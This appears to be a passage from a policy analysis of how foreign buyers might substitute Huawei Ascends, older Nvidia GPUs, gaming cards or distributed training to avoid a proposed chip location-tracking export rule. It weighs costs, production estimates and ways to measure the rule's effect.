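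American satellite makers lost market share in these years, but estimates of the loss differ widely. In one industry count, their share of the commercial market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. In another, it fell from about 63% in the late 1990s to 42% in the middle of the next decade. Makers sell only a couple of dozen large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a few orders can change the share by many percentage points. The collapse of the telecoms boom and the growth of European manufacturers also affected the figures.

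A 2007 Commerce Department survey tried to measure the rule's effect by asking American space companies what it had cost them. They reported $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or about $590 million a year. A later survey put the loss at between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009 to 2012, or about $250 million to $500 million a year. The companies that supplied these numbers wanted looser rules and could not be certain why each customer had gone elsewhere.

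ITAR's satellite rule did more than require reporting. It delayed orders, restricted what engineers could tell their customers and ruled out cheap Chinese launches, so a buyer had practical reasons to avoid it even if they trusted the American government completely. European manufacturers could also build satellites as good as the American ones, while Chinese chipmakers cannot yet match American accelerators. Both differences suggest that a location check would drive away fewer buyers than ITAR did, at least until Chinese chips catch up.

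The "ITAR-free" label was also unreliable. American authorities concluded that some of the components were controlled, and Thales Alenia Space gave up the line around 2013. An Ascend buyer could have a similar problem, because BIS already presumes that American technology went into the chip illegally.

### How to measure the mechanism's own effect

Nvidia's new contract terms come close to a natural experiment, because foreign neoclouds must now adopt Fleet Intelligence while foreign banks and telephone companies that buy the same chips need not. An analyst could compare how the two groups' purchases change:

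effect of the mechanism = change in Nvidia's share among neoclouds − change in Nvidia's share among other foreign buyers

In a made-up example, Nvidia's share of new accelerator orders falls from 95% to 89% among foreign neoclouds and from 95% to 93% among other buyers. The mechanism would account for 4 percentage points of the 6-point fall among neoclouds, and price, politics and better Chinese chips for the rest. This assumes that those other causes affect both groups equally. Commerce's new licence requirements for five countries could make that assumption false if neoclouds are more common in those countries, so the analyst should compare buyers within the same country.

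The share of buyers who leave because of the mechanism has to come from orders and bids, including failed ones. Sales figures would be misleading while chips are scarce, because other customers would buy the chips that suspicious customers turn down, and Huawei would have few to sell abroad.

Second-hand prices would be a separate test. The Chip Security Act applies to new exports, so identical GPUs with and without a reporting duty could be on sale in the same city. If the GPUs without the duty sold for 5% more, buyers would be putting the cost of the mechanism at about 5% of the chip's price. Smugglers would also pay extra for an untracked chip, so the test would work best in countries far from the usual smuggling routes, such as Germany or Japan.

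Voluntary use of Fleet Intelligence would be less informative, because the companies that install it are the ones that mind it least, and some that don't may already have monitoring software. Commerce could learn more by using its power under the Act to vary the mechanism by region, with pings in one group of similar countries and attestations in another. It would need to collect order data from both groups before and after the rule took effect. Commerce could then use the data in the yearly assessment of foreign chips that the bill requires.

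## What it costs to train on Huawei and other Chinese chips

A buyer who rejects an Nvidia chip because of a reporting duty needs another chip that can do the same work. Of the chips that American rules don't cover, Huawei's Ascends are the strongest made in quantity, so their drawbacks largely determine what a buyer gives up by avoiding a rule. Ascends come closest to Nvidia's chips in memory speed and are further behind in arithmetic. They do worst at training, the process of building a model from data. Developers also have to adapt their software, and Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand.

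### Speed and memory on paper

Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions built around the same processor. The 950PR has slower memory and went into mass production early in the year. The 950DT has faster memory and is the better match for Nvidia's B300. The table compares them using figures from Epoch AI's 2026 study of Huawei and Nvidia. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read from its memory.

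| Measure | Nvidia B300 | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 4 bits, in trillions of operations per second | 13,500 | 2,000 | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| Price | About $40,000 | About $20,000 | The Ascend costs half as much |
| Peak speed per dollar, in trillions of operations per second | 0.34 | 0.10 | 3.4 times |
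| Memory bandwidth per dollar, in gigabytes per second | 0.2 | 0.2 | None |

Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT because Huawei has not published one. At $15,000, the gap in speed per dollar would shrink from 3.4 times to about 2.5, and at $25,000 it would grow to 4.2.

The 4-bit figures also overstate the gap for training, since developers usually train in higher-precision formats. DeepSeek, for example, trains at 8 bits. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the newsletter Tech Buzz China, puts Nvidia's lead at about five to one in equivalent formats.

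A chip rarely reaches its peak speed. Huawei's previous flagship, the 910C, has 76% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit calculations. But DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60% as well as the H100, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

### Why training suffers more than serving a finished model

Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times:

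1. Each chip runs a batch of text through the model and measures how wrong its predictions are.
2. It works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter, one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model, should change.
3. The chips exchange their results and update the parameters together.
4. The next cycle starts when the slowest chip has finished.

The first two steps are mostly arithmetic, where Ascend chips are weakest. In the third step, thousands of chips wait for one another, so a slow connection or a single failure can delay the whole cluster.

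Running a finished model, called inference, uses a chip differently from training. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads every active parameter from memory but does only one multiplication and one addition with each. Suppose a model uses 48 billion parameters per token, stored in one byte each. A 950DT needs 12 milliseconds to read them and only about 0.1 milliseconds for the arithmetic. A B300 reads twice as fast, so it would produce the token in about half the time, even though its arithmetic is five times faster.

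Real servers handle many users at once, so each pass over the parameters produces many tokens and arithmetic speed matters more. In Cunningham's model of a full system, Nvidia's GB300 (a B300 sold in a system with Nvidia's own central processors) has 2.9 to 3.3 times the serving throughput of a 950DT. A server can also run many independent copies of a model, so a broken chip stops only one copy.

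Huawei's cloud division has measured good serving speeds on the older 910C, with up to 2,400 tokens per second per chip and each user waiting about 50 milliseconds for a token (Xiao et al., 2025, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod*). At 20 tokens a second per user, one chip serves about 120 people at once. The 2,400 figure is a peak from Huawei's own engineers, and everyday use would probably be slower.

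For training, what matters is delivered throughput, the work a cluster completes after idle time and breakdowns:

delivered throughput = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × share of time spent making progress

Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as a 910C or a 950DT. Raw speed accounts for a factor of about five, which leaves a factor of 1.6 to 2. Huawei's best published utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations, is about 30%. If utilisation explained the whole remaining factor, Nvidia's clusters would be running at 48% to 60%. Breakdowns and restarts probably account for some of that factor.

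The estimate of eight to ten is less certain than the paper figures because it comes from an engineering model rather than from running the same job on both machines. Its direction is well supported, though, because Huawei's chips have to spend more of their time communicating.

### The price of the same training work

Matching one Nvidia B300 in training takes eight to ten Huawei Ascends. The B300 costs about $40,000, and the Ascends, at $20,000 each, cost $160,000 to $200,000, or four to five times as much. Moving serving to Ascends costs much less, because about three of them can replace one Nvidia chip for $58,000 to $66,000 in total, or about one and a half times its price.

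The Malaysian cloud company that wants 10,000 accelerators would pay about $400 million for B300s. It would need 80,000 to 100,000 Ascends to match them in training, at a cost of $1.6 billion to $2 billion. That many chips would be at least a quarter of the 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. It would need about 30,000 Ascends, costing $600 million, to match the B300s in serving. A company would have to object very strongly to a tracking rule to pay the training price, but one that only runs finished models might consider paying the serving price. Substitution is therefore more likely among companies that serve models than among those that train large ones.

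These sums cover only the chips, but adding electricity leaves the total at four to five times Nvidia's. Epoch AI lists a rated power of 700 watts for the 910C and 1,200 watts for the B300. If a 950DT draws as much as a 910C, eight to ten of them need 5.6 to 7 kilowatts, roughly five times as much as one B300. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, four years of electricity would cost $16,000 to $20,000 for the Ascends and $3,400 for the B300. Finding a site with five times the power supply may be harder than paying for the electricity. China subsidises energy for data centres that use its less efficient domestic chips, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China.

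Networking would probably raise the ratio. Nvidia links 72 chips with copper cables inside one rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses optical links to join 384 chips across 16 racks. Epoch AI notes that large systems of this kind need more switches and optical modules, which use power and fail more often. The chip prices also exclude the cost of engineers to adapt the software and the cost of waiting months for delivery.

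The comparison assumes that the buyer can get a B300 at the normal price. If a Chinese company pays 1.5 to 2 times that for a smuggled one, or $60,000 to $80,000, the Ascends cost only two to 3.3 times as much.

Recent prices in China have reduced the difference further. In October 2026, dealers were asking over $100,000 per chip for an H200 server. An H200 has about 40% of a B300's 16-bit speed, so by Cunningham's ratio it does the training work of three or four 910Cs. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 910C costs about $26,000, so those chips would cost roughly $80,000 to $100,000. At the October price, a smuggled H200 therefore had little or no cost advantage left. Buyers who still paid that price probably could not get enough Ascends or did not want to move their software.

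### What it costs to move the software

Most AI developers have built their training code around Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much younger. Epoch AI described developers' complaints about bugs, crashes and poor documentation in its July 2025 newsletter. Huawei was sending its own engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the Chinese speech and AI company iFlytek to help move their code to CANN.

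According to a widely repeated estimate, switching to Chinese chips adds at least 50% to a project's time and cost. The estimate comes from one researcher quoted by the South China Morning Post on 10 August 2026, in an article that Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s top AI is still trained on Nvidia chips* summarises. A week later, ChinaTechNews's *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) applied the figure to moving an established operation onto Huawei's Ascend chips.

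A single researcher's estimate is weak evidence for an industry-wide premium. It may already include some of the extra chips, so multiplying it by the hardware penalty could count the same cost twice. The premium should also fall as a laboratory gains experience. If a laboratory paid 50% extra on its first project and 10% on each of the next four, its average premium would be 18%. A company starting from scratch has no old code to convert, but it still has to find engineers who know CANN.

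Huawei and its customers are working to reduce the premium. The Ascend 950 has hardware support for the way CUDA programs organise their work, which earlier Ascends lacked. At the end of September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools, including libraries for calculation and for communication between chips (Uko 2026, *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*). On 1 December DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the system it uses to serve models on Ascends, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu 2026) in China's state-run Global Times.

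Analysts disagree about how mature Huawei's software is. Epoch AI's 2026 study still puts Huawei's CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Both views may be right for different companies. DeepSeek, unlike a Malaysian bank, has unusually skilled programmers and a strong reason to use Huawei's chips. The published tools should make the move easier for the bank, but the biggest improvements so far seem to be in serving models.

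The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on a Chinese AI conference, also counts engineering time as a cost of domestic chips. Engineers who spend months converting code cannot spend that time improving the model, and the chips' purchase price does not include that loss.

### Training runs on Chinese chips

Reports that a model was "trained on Huawei" can refer to different stages of training. Pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from large amounts of text, needs the most computing power. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems, and much of that work is running the model repeatedly, as when serving users. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, wrote in mid-June that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips.

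Smaller and less prominent models had done so for some time. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the first report of a language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware came in January 2024, when iFlytek released Spark 3.5. Huawei trained its own Pangu Ultra on about 6,000 Ascend processors and reported the 30% utilisation mentioned above. Huawei makes the chips and tuned the run carefully, so other developers may do worse.

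#### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

The strongest claim came from Meituan, a food-delivery company. On 30 June 2026 it said it had trained and run a new model, LongCat-2.0, entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, greatly reduces the arithmetic needed.

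Meituan's own description, *LongCat-2.0*, is vaguer about the hardware. It refers to "AI ASIC superpods", meaning large groups of specialised AI chips, without naming the chip or saying how many it used. Meituan says that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days" and covered more than 35 trillion tokens. It also says that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model, which suggests that the cluster was reasonably stable.

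Cunningham checked whether these claims fit together. A common rule of thumb multiplies the active parameters by the number of training tokens and by six:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training runs a tenth of that size. Cunningham assumed chips like the Ascend 910B, which Epoch AI rates at 376 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and 30% utilisation. He allowed for a cluster that makes progress 40% to 75% of the time. With 60%, the sum is:

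1.0 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.76 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 0.60 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.7 million chip-days

That is about a month on 50,000 chips. Cunningham's range would give a total of roughly 1.4 million to 2.6 million chip-days, which is consistent with Meituan's "millions".

It is still uncertain which chip Meituan used. Meituan said that each accelerator had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes, so Cunningham ruled out the 910C, which has 128. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that others had inferred it was a 910C, partly from clues pointing to 64 gigabytes per die. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a 910C contains two. If Meituan counted each die as an accelerator, a 910C would fit both sets of clues, and the 50,000 accelerators would be 25,000 910Cs. The total computing power would be about the same either way.

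Meituan reports that LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing faults in real software. The makers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 report scores of 58.6 and 69.2. Cunningham writes that independent tests placed LongCat-2.0 closer to smaller models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The run is good evidence that a Chinese company can complete large-scale pre-training on Chinese chips. Meituan has not said how long the run took or how much of the chips' peak speed it achieved, so the run does not show whether the estimated cost penalty is accurate.

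#### DeepSeek's R2 and V4

DeepSeek had less success at first. The authorities reportedly persuaded it to use Ascends for its R2 model, but it ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and the limits of CANN. It returned to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascends for serving, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*. Epoch AI adds that Huawei sent engineers to help but still could not complete a training run.

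DeepSeek released a preview of its next model, V4, on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Ascends. Reuters later reported that Ascends did some of the training, but Huawei did not specify which stage in its announcement. According to a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent chips.

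Cunningham calculates that such a fleet could serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of V4's post-training, but he found no proof that it was used for pre-training. Other reports suggest that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips. According to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled chips to build a new model. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it "far-fetched".

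#### A larger run

Developers can partly make up for weaker chips by training for longer. Cunningham estimates that pre-training Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took perhaps 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot has not published its token count, so he used LongCat's. He calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete such a run in about 49 days (range 33 to 146). The same number of GB300s would take around five days.

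The final training run may use a fifth or less of the computing power that goes into developing a model, since researchers first have to test designs and data. Cunningham therefore thinks a laboratory would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year. If all were 950DTs, it would take between a sixth and a third of Huawei's 2026 output of that chip.

### How many Ascends Huawei can make

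Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. That is far more than the 200,000 a year that supporters of the Chip Security Act have quoted. Because memory is the first component Huawei runs short of, Epoch estimated how many chips each source of memory could supply. It then converted the chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's. The last column uses the same method.

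| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT | About 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggled memory | About 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | About 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | About 40,000 |

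These add up to about 870,000, close to Epoch AI's median of 880,000. Nvidia will make an estimated 5.9 million chips in the same year, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output, measured in H100 equivalents, is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the favourable end of the uncertainty range, it is only 6%.

The total of 1.5 million matches Huawei's expectations as the Wall Street Journal reported them. The split between chips is less certain. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the estimate highly speculative. Half of the chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for prefill, the stage of serving in which a model reads the user's prompt. Developers who want chips for training would mostly compete for the other half.

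#### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor. China makes little of it, so Huawei has relied on imports. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research company SemiAnalysis. China ended up with about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the remaining stockpile in 2026.

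Patel and colleagues predicted that Chinese HBM would support only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026, close to Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000. Patel's group also thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei put it in half its output, for use in the stage of work that slower memory hurts least. Forecasts based on HBM alone can therefore miss changes in chip design.

#### The factory process and equipment controls

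Huawei also has trouble making the processors themselves. It once got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in breach of export controls. For new chips it depends mainly on China's SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chip.

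Defects make large chips especially expensive. If they fall at random, a chip with twice the area has to avoid twice as many of them:

yield of the larger chip = (yield of the smaller chip)^(larger area ÷ smaller area)

Yield is the share of chips that work. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, yield would fall to about 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres, the size used in the 950, and about 18% for one of 665 square millimetres, the size used in the 910C. This is probably why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller. McGuire points out that the 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C and suggests that Chinese factories may be struggling.

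Equipment controls caused much of this difficulty, but they have gaps. Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American controls six months later or not at all, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile tools. Older Dutch lithography machines that can make chips of the 910C's generation remained legal to sell. The MATCH Act, the equipment bill in the Senate's defence package, would restrict such sales further. That would make Ascends scarcer and raise the cost of substitution, even for buyers not covered by any tracking rule.

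### How the gap may change by 2030

Nvidia is improving its chips faster than Huawei is. Epoch AI expects the gap in peak speed between the two companies' best chips to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. The price of substitution won't necessarily rise by as much, since Nvidia may charge more for each chip.

Huawei's total output depends on how quickly China can make HBM. The scenarios below are Epoch AI's, in H100-equivalents.

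| Year and assumption | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | 23 million | Under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | Nearly 100 million | About 1% |
| 2028, plus smuggled HBM worth ten times the domestic supply | About 11 million | Nearly 100 million | About 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | No forecast | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

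Epoch AI calls the amount of smuggling in the third row implausibly large because it would cost more than $40 billion. The second row is probably too low because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory. If Huawei kept making 750,000 chips a year like the 950PR, those chips alone would add nearly 380,000 H100-equivalents, but Huawei's share would still be under 2%.

The shortfall should come mostly from scarce memory in 2026, but about equally from scarce memory and lower computing power per gigabyte by 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the total gap for chips with Chinese HBM is nearly 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11 times, but Nvidia's lead per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times.

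Huawei's position is better in memory bandwidth, where its output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Memory bandwidth matters most for running models, so buyers who only run them may find substitutes sooner than those who train them.

Huawei's main plan for catching up is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits to fit more transistors in the same area. It will try the method on phone chips first and bring it to the Ascend line in 2030. Stacking large, hot AI chips is much harder than stacking phone chips, and Nvidia's stacked chips should arrive in 2028. But American export controls don't cover most of the machines used to bond the layers, so Huawei can buy them.

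Better software could also narrow the gap faster than these forecasts suggest, because they cover only peak speed. If Huawei raised utilisation in training from 30% to 45%, each chip would do 50% more work.

### Cambricon and the other Chinese makers

Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier, but others have grown quickly. Cambricon, whose customers include ByteDance, shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025. Iluvatar CoreX had delivered about 52,000 by mid-2025, and Biren says it has more than 10,000 in use. Alibaba and Baidu also design their own chips, Baidu through its subsidiary Kunlunxin.

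Domestic chips passed 50% of China's AI chip market by July 2026, but Nvidia still dominated the training of leading models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Chinese companies will have about 3.5 million domestic AI chips in 2026, including about a million made abroad, but want more than 5 million (China Money Network, 2026, *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage*). Chinese makers therefore have few chips to spare for foreign buyers who want to avoid tracking.

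The combined output of Chinese chipmakers overstates what any one developer can use for training. Their chips differ in software, connections and number formats, and Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone had trained a single model across several brands. A company can still use other brands to serve customers or test small models, and save its Ascends for the main training run. The makers also compete for scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as rival chipmakers expand.

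Developers are still short of computing power. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, released its M4 model in December 2026, and its founder scored it 50 out of 100. He blamed limited computing power, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). To get more, Tencent has agreed to rent 100,000 graphics processors in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle.

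## Older, consumer and already installed GPUs

A developer who cannot get enough Ascends can still avoid a tracking rule by using Nvidia chips the rule does not cover. Nvidia sold some before the rule took effect. Others are too slow to fall under export category 3A090, or are gaming cards, which the Chip Security Act exempts. All of them run CUDA, so the developer does not have to convert any software.

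### The share that predates a mandate

Suppose the world's AI computing power grows by a factor *g* each year and every chip sold after a mandate starts carries a mechanism. If the installed total is S on the first day, it is S × gᵗ after *t* years. Before retirements, the older chips still amount to S, so their share is:

share = S ÷ (S × gᵗ) = 1 ÷ gᵗ

Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates *g* at 3.3, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That estimate includes 2023, when the H100 set off a surge in sales. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew by a factor of about six in 2023 and has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 18 November 2026 that computing capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year.

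| Growth per year | Share after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times (average since 2022) | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 2.6 times (latest year) | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 2 times (a further slowdown) | 50% | 25% | 13% |

The latest rate better suits a mandate that would start in 2027, and it leaves twice as large a share uncovered after three years as the long-run average does. Both results are minimums because the formula assumes that every new chip is covered, but the Act would exempt chips in the United States. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022. About 10% has gone to China.

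### The old chips keep working

Older chips can stay in use even as their share of computing power falls sharply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100 of 2020, fell from 86% of all Nvidia computing power in early 2023 to 21% in late 2024. Ampere's total computing power fell by only about 2%.

The old stock also grows until the mandate starts. Chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and about 16 million of them were probably running. The total was roughly three times that of a year earlier, so about 13 million were sold in 2025. If annual sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total will reach about 53 million at the end of 2026 and 137 million at the end of 2027, when the Act's requirement would take effect if the Act became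 law this month. At current shares, about 25 million of the 137 million would be outside both the United States and China. That is more than 35 times Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

Buyers could add to the stock by ordering early, as Chinese buyers of high-bandwidth memory did in December 2024. Those buyers had four weeks before the memory controls took full effect, while the Act would give chip buyers a year.

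The requirement would reach some already installed chips later, because American export law counts a change of end user within a country as a transfer. A Malaysian company that sold its H100s to another company in Malaysia after the rule took effect would need a governance mechanism for them.

Old chips can still train large models. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s over roughly three months, using some 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice as many as Meituan used to train LongCat-2.0. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia has sold about a million A100s and A800s (a version for China) since early 2022.

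### An A100 and an H100 against a current chip

The B300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, is a fair benchmark for a current chip, although Nvidia has started shipping Blackwell's successor, Rubin. The first four rows below come from Epoch AI's sales data, which lists a slightly higher power and price for the B300 than Epoch AI's study of Huawei does. The last two rows are calculated from the first four.

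| Measure | A100 | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, relative to an H100 | 0.32 | 1 | 2.53 |
| Rated power | 400 watts | 700 watts | 1,400 watts |
| Price when new | $12,000 | $25,000 | $43,000 |
| Price when new, per H100-equivalent | $38,000 | $25,000 | $17,000 |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 1,270 watts | 700 watts | 550 watts |
| Highest sensible resale price | $4,700 | $16,600 | Not applicable |

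One B300 has the same rated computing performance as eight A100s. The real gap may be smaller, since a Blackwell chip trained a GPT-3-sized model about twice as fast as an H100 in benchmark results that Nvidia published in November 2024. For the same rated performance, A100s use 2.3 times as much electricity as B300s, and H100s use about a quarter more than B300s.

Second-hand dealers mostly publish asking prices, so the table shows the most that a buyer should pay if new B300s are easy to get. An A100 does as much work as $5,400 worth of B300, but uses about 225 watts more to do it. That adds roughly $630 in electricity over four years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which leaves a maximum price of about $4,700. The actual price will be higher when new chips are scarce, and in May 2026 Epoch AI reported that rental prices for GPUs had risen about 30% that year.

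Running an A100 that is already paid for costs only about $280 a year in electricity, so owners have little reason to scrap old chips until they need the space or the power supply for new ones. They then sell the old chips to buyers with spare power, some of whom may want chips with no reporting mechanism.

There is less evidence on failures, and it does not always favour the newer chip. University of Illinois researchers studied a computing cluster with both A100s and H100s. They found that the H100s had memory errors about three times as often, but that their other critical hardware was more reliable. Second-hand chips may also have worn parts and no warranty.

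The number of chips matters more than these differences. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware problems. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 10,000 B300s would stop about five times a day, while the 80,000 A100s needed to match it would stop about 38 times a day, or every 40 minutes. The operator would need more spare machines and lose more work at each restart.

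### Gaming cards in servers

The export rules treat gaming cards more leniently than data-centre chips of the same speed. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a data-centre chip can fall into category 3A090 with a total processing performance (TPP) as low as 1,600 if its performance is high enough for its area. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres falls into the category only if its TPP is at least 4,800. Even then it can qualify for licence exceptions, though the exporter must notify the agency before shipping it to China. Nvidia designed the RTX 4090 D, a gaming card for China, with a TPP of about 4,700.

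The ordinary RTX 4090 exceeds the threshold, with a TPP slightly higher than the A100's 4,992. It launched at $1,599, or about $4,800 per H100-equivalent, compared with $25,000 for an H100. It is cheaper because it lacks features that are useful for training.

The RTX 4090's main weakness is memory. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter itself, its latest correction and the running averages that guide the next one. A model with 72 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,150 gigabytes, before counting intermediate results. That fills 48 RTX 4090s, which have 24 gigabytes each, but only 15 H100s. The 48 cards exchange data at about 32 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with 450 for H100s connected by Nvidia's dedicated links.

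Nvidia's licence for its gaming drivers forbids use in data centres, but this is unlikely to deter a buyer who is already evading export rules. Chinese workshops have moved the processors from RTX 4090s onto new boards with 48 gigabytes of memory and coolers slim enough to fit into servers. These machines are better suited to small models, and to running models that are already trained, than to large training runs.

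Gaming cards provide a modest amount of computing power. Manufacturers ship roughly 35 million graphics cards a year. If a typical card is as fast as an RTX 4060, which has about 6% of the speed of an H100, a year's shipments equal about 2 million H100s, or 6% of the computing power of the AI chips likely to be sold in 2026. Most of these cards go into home computers, so they would be hard to gather into a cluster.

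Workstation cards such as the RTX PRO 5500, which Chinese companies have ordered in the millions, may be a bigger gap. Whether the Act exempts a card depends on how its maker designs and markets it, so a customer's plan to put such cards in servers would not by itself bring them under the rule. When deciding whether a company markets its cards for data centres, Commerce could look at how the company sells them, including the size of the orders it accepts.

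### Training over the internet

A developer could also combine chips located in many places. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, and each step takes seconds. A model with 72 billion parameters, at two bytes each, has 144 gigabytes of updates to send, which would take 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second.

Newer methods, such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo (2023), let each site train independently for many steps before the sites combine their changes. The sites can also compress what they send. If each sent a hundredth of the data after every 30 steps, the same connection would need only about 12 seconds.

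Several groups have used such methods to train models over the internet. The table estimates the size of each run as 6 × parameters × training tokens, the rule of thumb used earlier for LongCat-2.0.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, by Prime Intellect | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience, by Nous Research | Began May 2025 | 40 billion | 20 trillion planned | 4.8 × 10²⁴ if completed |
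| Covenant-72B, by Covenant AI | Published March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |

Covenant-72B was the largest completed run of this kind when it came out, but it used only about a twentieth as many operations as LongCat-2.0. About 20 participants each used eight Nvidia B200 chips, giving the network the computing power of roughly 400 H100s. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

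These participants had similar, modern data-centre machines, because a slow member delays the others or contributes less. Old and consumer chips are better suited to other parts of the work. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, a May 2025 run on a 32-billion-parameter model, scattered machines of different types generated practice answers, and a central group of chips used them to improve the model. A slow machine there just produces fewer answers. In 2025 another start-up, Pluralis, opened a pre-training run to anyone whose GPU had at least 16 gigabytes of memory, but the model had only 7.5 billion parameters.

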